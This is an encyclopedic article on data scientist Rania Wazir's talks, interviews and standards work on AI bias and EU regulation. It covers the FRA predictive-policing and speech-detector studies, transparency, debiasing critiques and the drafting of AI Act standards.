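# Rania Wazir's talks, interviews and panel appearances on AI fairness and regulation

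## Wazir's background and first public appearances, 2019 to 2022

Rania Wazir is a mathematician and data scientist in Vienna who works on bias in artificial intelligence (AI) and helps write the technical standards that support European AI law. She co-founded the company leiwand.ai and leads its technical side. Since 2019 she has appeared at conferences, on panels, in podcasts and in the press, mostly to discuss how algorithms come to treat groups of people differently and what developers and regulators can do about it.

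Wazir came to AI fairness after working in mathematics and industry. According to the company biography *Rania Wazir, PhD*, she holds a bachelor's degree from Stanford and a doctorate from Brown University. Her CV lists postdoctoral research in Turin, product and project management at the firm Austria Card, and a post as adjunct professor of mathematics in Vienna until 2016. She became a freelance data scientist in 2017. From February 2018 she coordinated data4good, a Vienna Data Science Group initiative that matches data scientists with charities and social enterprises. That year she also began monitoring Facebook and Twitter for Amnesty International Italy, which publishes a "hate barometer" (*Barometro dell'Odio*) on offensive speech online.

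Wazir joined the AI committee of Austrian Standards, the national standards body, in March 2019. In 2021 she became the committee's vice-chair, an Austrian delegate to the European committee that writes AI standards, and technical lead of "fAIr by design", a research project on non-discriminatory AI. The company leiwand.ai followed in January 2022. IMA's *Rania Wazir*, a short biography from an Austrian organisation that has worked with her, describes it as a startup that helps others develop and use trustworthy AI. The term means AI shown to meet stated requirements such as fairness, transparency, accuracy and robustness.

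### Bias, the AI Act and harmonised standards

Bias, in this field, is a systematic difference in how a system treats or describes some people or groups compared with others. Suppose a company uses software to screen 100 men and 100 women for a job, and half of each group is qualified. The software invites 40 of the 50 qualified men and 10 of the 50 unqualified men. It invites 25 of the 50 qualified women and 25 of the 50 unqualified women. Comparing invitation rates shows no bias, because each group receives 50 invitations. Comparing errors does show bias, because the software rejects 20% of the qualified men and 50% of the qualified women. Whether a system is fair, meaning that it causes no unjustified disadvantage, therefore depends on a definition that somebody has to choose for each use.

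Bias does not always amount to discrimination in law. *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), gives the example of software that picks the next song from a playlist. The software may have a gender bias, but a different order of songs hardly puts anyone at a disadvantage.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI, and it regulates mainly by use. It bans a few practices and sets its strictest requirements, short of a ban, for high-risk systems, which include recruitment software. Most of those duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and places it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, who uses it professionally. The Act states requirements such as data quality and human oversight in general terms, and harmonised standards turn them into technical specifications. The European Commission requests these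 standards, and JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts them. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, after nearly all of Wazir's early appearances.

### Appearances before 2023

Wazir lists the events below. Unless the table gives her role, the entries do not show whether she lectured, sat on a panel or took part in some other way. The titles are not evidence of what she said.

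| Date | Event | Title or role |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2019 | Second Austrian Data Governance Conference | No title given |
| 4 June 2019 | Vienna Business Agency | "Digital Technology meets Social Innovation" |
| 5 June 2019 | Bertalanffy Center for the Study of Systems Science | Workshop on Health and ICT |
| 6 June 2019 | Netzpolitischer Abend (digital policy evening) | "KI: Vorzüge und Nachteile" ("AI: advantages and disadvantages") |
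| 19 September 2019 | Workshop in Bratislava | Election Observation and the Social Media |
| 7 November 2019 | Netzpolitischer Abend | "Social Media Monitoring" |
| 10 December 2019 | Complexity Science Hub | Workshop on Using Telecom Data for Social Good |
| 9 March 2020 | PRIME Movers One Day Conference | Expert participant, digitalisation track |
| 3 October 2020 | Women in Data Science Conference Vienna | Co-organiser |
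| October 2020 and March 2022 | ASIGMO Data Science intensive course | "Trustworthy AI" |
| 26 January 2021 | Data Science Salon webinar | "Impact of AI on freedom of expression in political competition" |
| 2 March 2021 | IDLaw 2021 panel | "The DSA and the DMA – change everything to change nothing?" |
| 8 March 2021 | Women in Data Science Conference, Central and Eastern Europe | Co-organiser |
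| 22 April 2021 | Fourth Austrian Data Governance Conference | No title given |

The title of the March 2021 panel refers to the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restrains the largest technology companies. Both were drafts at the time.

There is better evidence of what Wazir thought around the time of the January 2021 webinar, because it led to a policy paper that April. *Artificial Intelligence's (AI) Impact on Freedom of Expression* (Rabitsch, Wazir and Treml, 2021) bases its recommendations on the webinar and on a 2019 project in which data4good and Austrian election observers monitored social media during the parliamentary campaign, collecting more than a million posts and interactions. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) supported the paper, but its *Policy paper on AI and freedom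 of expression* page carries a notice that the organisation does not necessarily endorse it. Because Wazir wrote the paper with two other people, it shows what she was willing to put her name to in spring 2021, but it does not record what she said at the webinar or on the March panel.

Its main claim is that transparency in AI is a choice. Rabitsch and colleagues call the phrase "black box algorithm" a frequent smoke screen. Even if nobody fully understands an algorithm's inner workings, people with access can find out what data went in and observe what decisions come out. They can also read the objective, since a developer has to write it down as a formula or as code for the algorithm to work.

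The paper then discusses content moderation, in which platforms remove posts, and distinguishes two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate post that a filter removes. To address these, the paper calls for platforms to tell users what they removed and why, for users to be able to appeal to an independent body or a court, and for researchers to be able to draw random samples of deleted posts to estimate the error rate. A false negative is an illegal post that stays up. Random samples are of little help in finding these, because if one comment in 200 is illegal, a researcher has to read 4,000 to find about 20. Outside researchers would therefore need access to everything a platform publishes, as well as labelled examples to train their own filters.

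They also valued independent filters because people disagree about what is offensive. Men and women, for instance, judge online sexual harassment differently. If the platform's filter is the only one, the platform in effect sets the standard for everybody. They conceded that a company's business model may require secrecy for the algorithms that promote content, but they saw no such reason for moderation and asked for open-source moderation algorithms.

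Some of the complaints clearly come from practical experience. Facebook tied the amount of data a researcher could download to how many people used the researcher's app each day, but an app built only to collect data normally has no users. The draft DSA promised data access to "vetted researchers", but the authors objected that this covered academics and left out journalists and civil society groups.

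### The FRA study: a simulated feedback loop in policing

In 2021 Wazir led a consortium of data scientists and lawyers that ran two sets of experiments for FRA. The agency designed the research, analysed the findings further and wrote the report, so the policy opinions in it are the agency's. leiwand.ai's own article about the project, *Bias in Algorithms*, names the other members, among them Thomas Treml, a co-author of the OSCE paper, and Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna, who worked on the law. FRA published the report on 8 December 2022 (Pingen, 2023, *FRA Report on Use of AI in Predictive Policing*).

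The first set of experiments concerned software that predicts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. Patrols find crime where they go, their findings enter the records, and the records shape the next prediction. A simplified example shows how this loop can concentrate patrols in one district. Two districts start with equal patrols but have 60% and 40% of the crime, and the records contain only what patrols see. The first district then has 60% of the records and receives 60% of the patrols. Its share of the next records is 0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), or 69%, and in later rounds it rises to 77%, 84% and eventually towards 100%. If both districts have equal crime, the shares stay where they began, even if they began unequal. Reports from victims dampen the loop because they enter the records regardless of where the patrols are.

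The consortium built a fuller computer simulation of this. It fixed the true distribution of crime, the share of crimes that victims or witnesses report, and the chance that a patrol on the spot notices a crime, then let the distribution of patrols change from round to round. The data were artificial, but the figure of about 200 crimes a month came from real statistics, and the 20% reporting rate was based on German and Spanish surveys of crime victims.

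In the simplest run, the two districts had equal crime but began with 20% and 80% of the patrols. A simple rule that sent patrols in proportion to recorded crime kept that split for the whole simulation. Naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method, sent every patrol to the second district after about 40 weeks. Even when crime and patrols both started equal, naive Bayes amplified chance fluctuations in the data until it sent all patrols to one district. Over ten runs, each district ended up with all the patrols five times, in some cases after 75 weeks and in one after more than 400.

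According to the technical annex, the loop comes from the design of the system, and machine learning speeds it up. One sentence in the report suggests that a loop needs machine learning, but FRA also found runaway loops under the plain rule once crime differed between districts and few victims reported it.

Differences in reporting could also send most of the patrols to the district with less crime. This could happen when two districts had nearly equal crime but one reported more than twice as much of it as the other. It also happened when nobody reported anything and crime in the safer district was easier to see.

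A second simulation used 25 areas and a published model that treats crime somewhat like earthquakes, with one event raising the risk of others nearby. Police sent five times as many patrols to the areas with the highest predictions. The historical records showed more crime in five areas, although actual crime was the same everywhere. After a simulated year, the model's estimates had risen for those five and fallen for the rest. Even when the records matched actual crime exactly, the model came to overestimate crime in the worst areas, and it did so again on a map of 138 areas based on car thefts in Berlin in 2019.

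Cleaning the historical data therefore did little good. Higher reporting rates helped, and so did regularisation, a mathematical limit on extreme predictions. The simulation shows how feedback loops can arise, but not how often or how strongly they occur in real police forces, where officers can question a prediction and the software is usually a trade secret. FRA says that it aimed to study feedback loops, not to analyse systems in use.

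### The FRA study: tests of offensive-speech detectors

Companies rarely let outsiders test their filters, so the consortium built its own. It trained nine models, three each in English, German and Italian. In each language, Model 1 counted words and ignored their order. Model 2 used word embeddings, which represent words as numbers so that words of similar meaning lie close together. Model 3 adapted BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. The training data were about 92,000 English tweets, 42,000 German tweets and 40,000 Italian posts, each labelled as offensive or not. The Italian posts came from Amnesty's hate barometer, the project for which Wazir had been monitoring social media.

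The team then wrote test sentences from templates such as "I am […]" or "I hate all […]" and filled the gap with names for groups. This gave over 7,300 sentences in English and twice as many in German and in Italian, where nouns have masculine and feminine forms. The team judged about half of the sentences offensive. Only the name changed within a template, so any difference in the result was due to the name. The nine models made more than 110,000 predictions, and a sentence counted as flagged if the predicted probability of offence was above 50%.

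In English, the models on average flagged 60% of the harmless sentences that mentioned Muslims, 51% of those with "gay" and 38% of those with "Jew". The rate was very low for many other groups. In Italian, the averages ranged from 66% to 85% for terms linked to Muslims, Africans, Jews, foreigners, Roma and Nigerians. The German models reacted most strongly to "refugee". The English models missed 11% to 20% of the offensive sentences about Muslims, gay people and Jews, but about half of those about most other groups.

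The plainest case is a statement of one's own religion. FRA gives these average probabilities that the models assigned to the sentence being offensive:

| "I am …" | English | German (masculine / feminine) | Italian (masculine / feminine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 11% | 18% / 18% | 30% / 30% |
| Christian | 5% | 21% / 18% | 34% / 43% |
| Jewish | 33% | 18% / 19% | 67% / 47% |
| Muslim | 72% | 23% / 21% | 78% / 90% |

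Part of the bias came from the training posts, in which these names often appeared alongside abuse. But models for the same language were trained on the same posts and still differed in their bias, so the pre-trained components must also have contributed. In both German and Italian, Model 2 wrongly flagged masculine terms more often than feminine ones, and Model 3 did the reverse.

Single words affected the ratings far too much. One English model rated "Kill all Europeans" 73% likely to be offensive, but adding "Love" at the end lowered the rating to 45%, below the threshold. Some users already write "Juice" for "Jews" to escape detection. This complicates the OSCE paper's proposal of open-source filters, because anyone who can inspect a filter can also learn how to evade it.

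In a separate analysis of dialect, all three English models wrongly flagged 5.1% to 6.2% of the harmless posts most likely to be in African American English, against 3.3% to 3.8% of those least likely to be. The tool that identifies the dialect is unreliable on short texts, and the data did not include the authors' ethnic origin, so FRA did not call this bias against Black authors.

The percentages are a poor guide to what a filter would do on a real platform, because the English models classified 93% to 94% of ordinary test posts correctly but only 70% to 76% of the invented sentences, which were unlike anything in their training data. The percentages also describe the technology of 2021. The team chose the group names in advance and could have missed others that matter. The German Model 2 was right about half the time, no better than guessing, and when the team retrained it ten times the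 results varied widely. Nobody could establish why, even though the researchers had the model's data, code and objective, which was everything the OSCE paper had asked for. That access let them find the fault, as the paper had argued it would.

Despite these limits, the comparison between names within one template holds up, and the gaps there are too large to dismiss. Correcting the bias is harder, because if people really do direct more hatred at some groups, a filter trained to be neutral about those groups' names may miss more of the abuse. FRA recommended testing for bias before and after deployment, in the setting where the system will be used, and wanted trained people to make the final judgement on hateful content. leiwand.ai's *Bias in Algorithms* article went further and concluded that algorithmic decision systems in general are not yet fit for fully automated tasks. Two experiments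 on purpose-built models cannot support so broad a conclusion, and it comes from a company whose business is helping others make AI trustworthy.

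## Podcasts and press interviews on transparency and bias, 2023 to 2025

Wazir's interview on episode 39 of MOSTLY AI's *Data Democratization* podcast is still the fullest record of her views. It is dated 20 April 2023, four months after FRA published its study and less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. The host was Alexandra Ebert, chief trust officer of MOSTLY AI, which makes synthetic data.

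Wazir told Ebert that she first wanted to bring data science to charities and civil society groups, and soon noticed that she couldn't tell whether a well-meant product worked or did any good. That question led her to trustworthy AI and then to standards. She sees transparency as the foundation for both.

### Transparency, explainability and fairness

Wazir uses "transparency" to mean disclosing information about a whole system: what it is for, what mathematical function the developers optimised, how they tested the system, why they chose those tests, what the system affects and what affects it. Ebert remarked that regulators often use the word to mean only telling customers that they are dealing with AI.

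Explainability means showing which factors led a system to a particular decision and how the system combined them. A developer may want to see the weights inside the model, while a user wants to know which facts affected the decision.

Wazir used physics to illustrate the difference between transparency and explainability. Transparency about a physical principle would cover the experiments and background research that led somebody to propose it. Explainability would mean writing down the formula and deriving a conclusion from it. She called her distinction oversimplified and warned that some explainability experts would disagree with it. The analogy fits large neural networks least well, because their formulas have billions of terms and writing them down would not explain anything.

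Fairness requires somebody to act on the information that transparency provides. Wazir said that a developer who admits that the training data were biased, and that fixing them was not a priority, is being transparent but not fair. The customer can then decide whether to use the system anyway. Wazir thought it very hard, though, to be fair without being transparent.

An invented hiring system shows how the three differ. The software gives half a point for each year of experience and two points for a relevant degree, deducts 1.5 points for each year out of work, and invites everyone with at least four points.

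- **Transparency:** The provider discloses that it derived these points from ten years of the client's own hiring decisions, that most of the people hired were men, and that it tested only whether the software reproduced those decisions.
- **Explainability:** An applicant with six years' experience, a degree and one year out of work scores 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5 and receives a rejection. Without the gap the score would have been 5, so the gap decided the matter.
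- **Fairness:** A further test finds that the software rejects 15% of qualified men and 35% of qualified women, partly because more of the women took time out to raise children. Somebody has to decide whether the deduction is justified, and remove it if it is not.

The provider could publish all of this and still keep the deduction. The explanation given to the rejected applicant would be accurate, but it would not reveal the difference between men and women either, because that difference appears only when somebody compares many applicants.

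Wazir's claim about the reverse case needs qualifying, because a system could treat groups equally even if nobody disclosed anything about it, and outsiders can find some unfairness without documents. Testing with the template sentences in the FRA study, for instance, required only the ability to run the models. Her claim is more convincing when applied to making a system fair, because a tester who does not know where the data came from or what the developers optimised for can find a gap but will struggle to trace its cause. For hiring and medicine, she went further and said that fairness also requires explaining decisions to the people they affect. She also said that explanations can help testers look for bias in language systems too large to inspect, by showing which words drive a decision.

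As evidence that people want transparency, Wazir cited workshops that her company had held the year before. Participants from different industries chose different qualities of a trustworthy system, but practically everyone wanted transparency. She was probably referring to the four sector workshops that leiwand.ai describes in *Trustworthy AI in Practice*. *Trustworthy AI In Human Resources* reports that the first, on hiring, took place online on 18 January 2022 with 25 participants chosen by the organisers. People who accept an invitation to discuss trustworthy AI are not a cross-section of the public, and Wazir noted that the participants meant different things by transparency.

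### Documentation and its audiences

Ebert worried that ordinary consumers would be overwhelmed by this much detail. Wazir agreed that too much information can be as bad as none, but said that companies need not publish everything they document and that disclosure should depend on the audience. Developers and auditors need the details of a dataset, while consumers need to know that an audit took place or that the details reached the people who needed them.

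This is sensible for a loan applicant, who has little use for a description of how annotators labelled the data. But it requires the consumer to trust an auditor instead of the provider, and there may be no auditor, since, as Wazir said later in the same interview, the AI Act mostly requires self-assessment. The 2021 OSCE paper called for journalists and civil society groups to have direct access to platforms' data, whereas in the podcast most of the information passes between the businesses that build and check a product. Wazir had not dropped the older idea, however, and said in her closing advice that transparency also means letting people look inside a system.

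Her most concrete advice was to document datasets with "datasheets" and "nutrition labels", though she joked that she might be inventing the second name. These standard forms record who collected the data, why, who paid, which population the data come from, whether they include personal information and whether the collectors had permission to use it. They also record how the data were processed, who labelled them, what instructions the labellers had and how their work was checked.

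The labels matter because people disagree about how to assign them. In the hiring example, the 35% figure depends on who counts as qualified, and two recruiters might judge that differently. Wazir said that a developer who doesn't document the data is pretending there was only one way to collect and label it. Documentation also helps later developers judge whether the dataset suits a new purpose or can be combined with another.

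Wazir first cited trade secrets as a reason companies withhold information. She thought that firms are also uncomfortable disclosing how they manage risk and quality, because many do not manage them and would rather not admit it. If the law does not require this work, she said, the public should not be surprised when companies save money by not doing it.

Asked for a good example, Wazir could not think of an ordinary company and named Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. She praised it for disclosing its data, methods and even organisational structure, but added that it was a not-for-profit and that some of this is harder for a business. Hugging Face is in fact a for-profit company with venture capital investors, and already was in 2023. The correction supports her general case, since it means that a business can be fairly open and still attract investment.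 However, the company's openness does not extend to everything on its platform, because other developers upload most of the models there and decide how well to document them.

### fAIr by design

Wazir had been testing these ideas in "fAIr by design", a research project whose technical side she led. The project ran from April 2021 to March 2024, according to the *fAIr by design* record of the Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG), which funded it. Eight organisations took part, including two universities and Wazir's one-person firm. Gertraud Leimüller's consultancy, winnovation, coordinated the project, during which Leimüller and Wazir founded leiwand.ai. Wazir told Ebert that the company grew out of a realisation that a good AI product needs social science as well as technical skill.

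The project aimed to produce a general procedure and tools for preventing discrimination while a system is being developed. FFG's record lists five use cases, but Wazir spoke of four in the podcast. The organisations involved ranged from a startup to a charity, and the fields included health, transport and public radio. Some of these use cases involved complex optimisation that not everybody would call AI.

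Wazir said the cases differed but shared some steps. The team first asks who will use the system and whom it will affect. She found it amazing how many developers never ask this. The team then decides what fairness means in that setting, records the decision and the reasons for it, and tests the system against that definition at set stages. An outsider can check whether the developers followed their own definition, even if the outsider would have chosen a different one.

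*Integrating Fairness in AI Development*, a short paper by Reisinger and Wazir for a workshop in July 2024, describes how this went with three development teams. The main tool was the assurance case, a method from safety engineering that breaks a general claim into smaller ones that evidence can support or refute. For the hiring system, the general claim might be that the software treats qualified men and women alike, and a sub-claim might be that their rejection rates differ by no more than five percentage points. The 20-point difference found in testing refutes the sub-claim, so the team applies a remedy it agreed on beforehand, such as removing the deduction for career gaps, and tests again.

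The method also needs "challengers", people with or without technical training who point out whatever is unclear. A challenger might ask who decided which applicants were qualified, or why five points and not two.

Some companies did not know enough about data quality or systematic testing to begin fairness tests. The authors advised checking at the start whether companies knew enough, who would run each test and what data it needed. They also found that partners understood fairness differently, and headed one passage "You think you know what fairness means – until you ask others".

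The paper does not measure how much fairer the three systems became, so it supports the procedure only as a way of organising the work. It also acknowledges that the researchers were unable to work with larger, more established organisations. Those organisations have better data management but may face other problems.

### Hidden bias and *Lipstick on a Pig*

Late in the podcast, Wazir turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. She said they are hard to check because developers stack opaque layers: enormous datasets, enormous networks, and further training that teaches the system to hold a conversation. Methods for finding bias date from simpler models and detect one particular kind of bias. A developer who trains a model until it passes such a test may only have hidden the bias. She cited the paper "Lipstick on a Pig" but said she could not recall its examples.

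The paper concerns word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in Model 2 of the FRA study. Subtracting the list for "she" from the list for "he" and scaling the result to length one gives a gender direction, *g*. Researchers measured the gender bias of a word *w* by its projection on that direction, *w·g*. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed removing the bias by replacing each neutral word *w* with *w* − (*w·g*)*g*, which makes the projection zero. They also made neutral words equally distant from both words in pairs such as "he" and "she". In 2018 Zhao and colleagues instead trained new embeddings, GN-GloVe, that concentrate gender in a single number, which users can drop.

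Gonen and Goldberg (2019) objected in *Lipstick on a Pig* that words also carry gender through the words near them. In a simplified example, each word has two numbers, the first for gender. "Nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.5, 0.7) and "captain" is (0.6, −0.5). Setting the first number to zero leaves 0.8, 0.7 and −0.5. "Nurse" is then no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

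To measure this, they took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by the original definition, excluding words about gender such as "mother", and used a program to sort them into two groups by position alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested whether it could predict the original gender of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate in both tests. Finally, they checked how closely a word's original bias matched the share of male words among its neighbours.

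| Test | Bolukbasi method: ordinary / debiased | GN-GloVe: ordinary / debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two groups | 99.9% / 92.5% | 100% / 85.6% |
| Guessing the gender of 4,000 words | 98.25% / 88.88% | 98.65% / 96.53% |
| Correlation between a word's bias and its neighbours | 0.741 / 0.686 | 0.773 / 0.736 |

Debiasing therefore removed little of what the tests could detect. Wazir recalled the paper as showing that discriminatory associations survived but no longer showed up in simple analogies. Her account is right in substance, although both methods targeted a different measure, the projection. The first two tests used the most biased words, where traces are easiest to find, and the study didn't use the embeddings to make any decisions. Gonen and Goldberg argued that a résumé classifier could still learn from such traces to prefer men.

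It is harder to establish whether the same happens in modern models. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart. Fuentes and Mueller gave three models sentences from self-described experts and from beginners, averaged the internal activity for each set, and took the difference as the direction that represents a user's expertise. They then asked job-related questions that differed only in what the user mentioned about themselves, and compared the model's internal representation of the user's expertise with the difficulty of the language in its answers.

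The internal score changed with the user's race or gender, although the difficulty hardly did. The differences did not always follow stereotypes. For example, one model gave high scores to users who described themselves as low-income, Hispanic or Black. The evidence on race and gender is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because according to a caption to the main results, there were no significant differences between those groups, and the caption does not specify the measure.

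When Fuentes and Mueller had the smallest model judge 111 applications for an IT job, it recommended hiring 49.6% of the candidates. Artificially raising the model's internal expertise score increased that share to 74.6%, and lowering the score reduced it to 24.8%. This shows that artificially changing the score can change hiring decisions, but not that the score leads the model to discriminate in ordinary use. The three models were small and dated from 2024.

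In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 45,000 prompts. They concluded that safety training makes models avoid stereotypes when a question is obviously about bias, but that the stereotypes return in less obvious tasks. Some of their results fit this conclusion. When filling in blanks about Indian castes, the models refused 8.7% of the prompts with negative descriptions but only 1% of those with positive ones, such as which group people considered "pure". The answers they gave almost always followed the stereotype.

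Other results from the same study show the opposite. When the models had to choose openly between groups, they refused only 16% of the time, and 98% of their answers were stereotypical. GPT-5.4-mini was less stereotypical when completing sentences, a supposedly hidden test, than when choosing openly (57% against 100%). The data show that measured bias depends heavily on how the question is asked and that refusals can conceal bias, but not that models regularly give unbiased answers to open tests and biased answers to hidden ones.

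Some evidence also goes against Wazir's worry. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) replaced group names with cues characteristic of each group. When the text contained enough information to answer the question, the three closed commercial models tested were highly accurate and showed almost no bias. Their hidden associations were less stereotyped than those of models whose weights anyone can download. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting a model reason before it answers reduces some but not all hidden bias.

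Gonen and Goldberg could compare embeddings with and without the correction. Fuentes and Mueller, and Kumar and colleagues, examined finished models, so they can show that bias remains where a standard test would miss it, but not that training moved it there. Wazir said only that a fix may hide a bias, which is well supported. A fix can also do damage elsewhere. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four correction methods to ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias, such as gender, often affected others, such as religion or race.

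Wazir gave her own example, in which she asked a chatbot other than ChatGPT to complete "Daniel is to secretary as Sue is to what?" It answered that Dan is to executive as Sue is to secretary, contradicting her prompt. One answer from an unnamed chatbot proves little. Wazir said it was a little unfair to call the system sexist, because it learned from people's data and people are biased.

### Other interviews and the Algorithmic Bias Risk Radar

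Wazir also appeared on Ronke Babajide's podcast *Women In Technology Spotlight*. The undated episode notes list reliable AI, language processing, social media monitoring and standards work as her subjects, but don't include her arguments.

Wazir often shares German-language press coverage with Leimüller, leiwand.ai's chief executive, so her own contribution can be hard to identify. The company's *Newsroom* page summarises the articles in a sentence or two of English, without dates or quotations. It credits both founders with two pieces, one on how bias gets into AI systems and one on why AI is sexist and what to do about it. It names Leimüller alone for an article on stereotyped images of women and for an interview in the magazine *Woman* about apps that imitate the dead. For an interview with the technology site futurezone, it names only the company. Wazir evidently put her name to the first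 two pieces, but the company wrote the summaries, and they contain nothing identifiably hers.

The futurezone interview was about the Algorithmic Bias Risk Radar, or ABRRA, a tool to warn of discrimination before anyone builds or buys an AI system. On its *ABRRA* page, the company promises a database with "thousands" of AI incidents, meaning documented cases in which a system did harm, and expects it in 2026. One kind of case the page describes is job recommendation software that mostly showed women part-time work in nursing or cleaning and showed men technical jobs.

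According to FFG's *Algorithmic Bias Risk Radar* record, the applicants planned to link the incidents in a knowledge graph, a network of related facts, and search it for similarities and patterns using statistics and machine learning, including language models. Someone planning a hiring system could then see which groups similar systems had harmed and test for those problems first. The applicants listed incomplete data and made-up output from the language models among the main risks.

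Such a tool can only warn of harms that people have reported. A group whose complaints rarely reach the press would seem safe, much as a district where victims seldom call the police seemed safe in the FRA simulations. A search that finds no reports should therefore not replace testing.

The project with the Vienna University of Technology ran from June 2024 to November 2025. The summary of the final report describes a finished incident database as the basis for an early-warning tool. According to the summary, the data quality and the agreement between labellers were good, but it includes no figures for either, no incident count, and no mention of a completed tool.

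leiwand.ai has a commercial interest in all of this. On *We Make AI Trustworthy* it offers to prepare clients' systems for the quality standards that regulation requires, and on *AI Tech & Solutions* it seeks partners for technology that tests AI against EU law. When Wazir advises companies to document their systems, involve social scientists and test for bias early, she is also recommending what her company sells.

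## Talks on the AI Act and its technical standards, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act was still a draft when Wazir appeared on MOSTLY AI's podcast in April 2023. Ebert asked whether it would require companies to be very transparent. Wazir said this was hard to tell, because much was undecided and the draft mostly called for self-assessment, with certification only in special cases. She thought sustainability reporting, liability rules and watchdog groups might push companies further.

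### Self-assessment and other pressures

The final Act also relies largely on self-assessment. Under Article 43, a provider of recruitment software checks its own system against the requirements. A provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do the same only if it follows harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for such checks. AI in products such as medical devices goes through that product's usual assessment, which often involves a notified body. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarifies that adding AI to a product does not automatically require the manufacturer to use a notified body if product law allows another route.

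Wazir thought that companies reporting on their environmental and social impact would eventually have to include their AI systems. The EU has since limited these sustainability reporting duties to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. This excludes most startups, so the duties have put less pressure on companies than she expected.

Wazir also thought that providers might disclose more to reduce the risk of lawsuits. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order providers of high-risk systems to hand over evidence, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive gives courts a similar power for software in general, if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant has a plausible case and the manufacturer refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product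 was defective. This gives companies a good reason to keep records. However, the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination alone, so it would not help an applicant rejected by biased software.

The final Act lets any person or organisation, including watchdogs, complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products against EU law. After the political deal on the Act in December 2023, leiwand.ai welcomed the law in an unsigned article, *The EU AI Act*, but asked who would enforce it and what effect a complaint would have.

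Wazir said in the podcast that standards were "obviously lagging behind" a technology that had much more funding. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one. Wazir had also hoped that having the law in place would motivate the people writing standards to keep up, but the EU postponed the law, partly because the standards were late.

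### What small companies need

On 11 July 2024, the day before the EU published the final Act, Wazir spoke at a workshop run by HS Booster, an EU-funded service that helps research projects contribute to standards. The slides, *EU AI Act and Standards* (2024), list the problems that small and medium-sized companies face with the Act: it is high-level, a company may not know whether it applies to its product or what exactly to do, and it has an "over-simplified view" of how businesses build AI together. Wazir wanted something clear, simple and effective.

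The slides do not explain the remark about oversimplification, but an invented case shows what the difficulty might be. A five-person firm adapts a large company's language model to rank job applicants, and its customer, a recruitment agency, adds scoring rules. The firm has to account for a model whose training data it has never seen, and for results that depend partly on the agency's rules.

Wazir suggested that a company begin by asking what quality control it already has, what its requirements and values are, and what is new because of AI. Standards would then help with communication, testing, the system's whole life cycle, and deciding who is responsible for what.

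This answers what to do better than whether the Act applies, which depends on definitions in the law. Companies also have to budget for the standards themselves, since DIN, the German standards body, charges at least €173.40 for the draft on risk management alone (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). The 2026 amendments let all small companies, not just the very smallest, set up a simplified quality management system.

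### The standards Wazir works on

Wazir describes her standards work in a profile for StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that pays experts to take part in standardisation. The 2024 slides list her as project editor of two international standards, ISO/IEC 12792 and ISO/IEC 23282. A project editor maintains the draft and proposes how to deal with comments on it.

**ISO/IEC 12792** is a taxonomy of transparency. In the podcast, Wazir described the project as working out everything somebody could ask about an AI system. What matters depends on who is asking, what the system is for and what stage it has reached. In the StandICT.eu profile, Wazir explains that this information helps other companies build on a system safely, deployers use it properly, and auditors and regulators do their work. A taxonomy gives them all a common vocabulary but does not itself oblige a company to publish anything.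 Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's official standards portal, lists the standard as published in 2025. JTC 21 is writing a separate European standard on transparency.

**ISO/IEC 23282**, still in development in July 2026, covers how to evaluate systems that process language. It gives developers guidance on choosing, applying and interpreting measures of a system's quality, and sets requirements for the technical resources used in testing, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces with a JTC 21 task group. Such rules matter because a company free to choose its own test could report whichever result looked better. In the FRA study, the English models did far better on ordinary posts than on invented sentences.

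**prEN 18283**, the European draft standard on managing bias, is the draft closest to Wazir's main subject. She calls it one of the first standards with detailed requirements for detecting and managing bias. A StandICT.eu fellowship paid for some of her work on it. The project began in August 2024, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* project page. It covers bias in any data used to build or test a system, and bias from design choices in the algorithm.

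The official scope refers to the AI Act and includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want, judged by their own specifications for the system. In the earlier hiring example, the provider might have deliberately specified that the software deduct points for career gaps, and could then try to excuse the result as intended. The reference to the AI Act should prevent this, because the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The final text will need to make that clear.

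The standard is also unlikely to set a limit on acceptable bias. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), Bisconti and Galisai argue that bias depends on context and needs testing in realistic scenarios, and that a standard for all sectors cannot set one meaningful threshold. They propose that general standards describe methods and evidence, and that sector-specific standards set the limits. A hiring company could therefore follow prEN 18283 and still have to decide for itself whether a five-point gap between men and women is acceptable.

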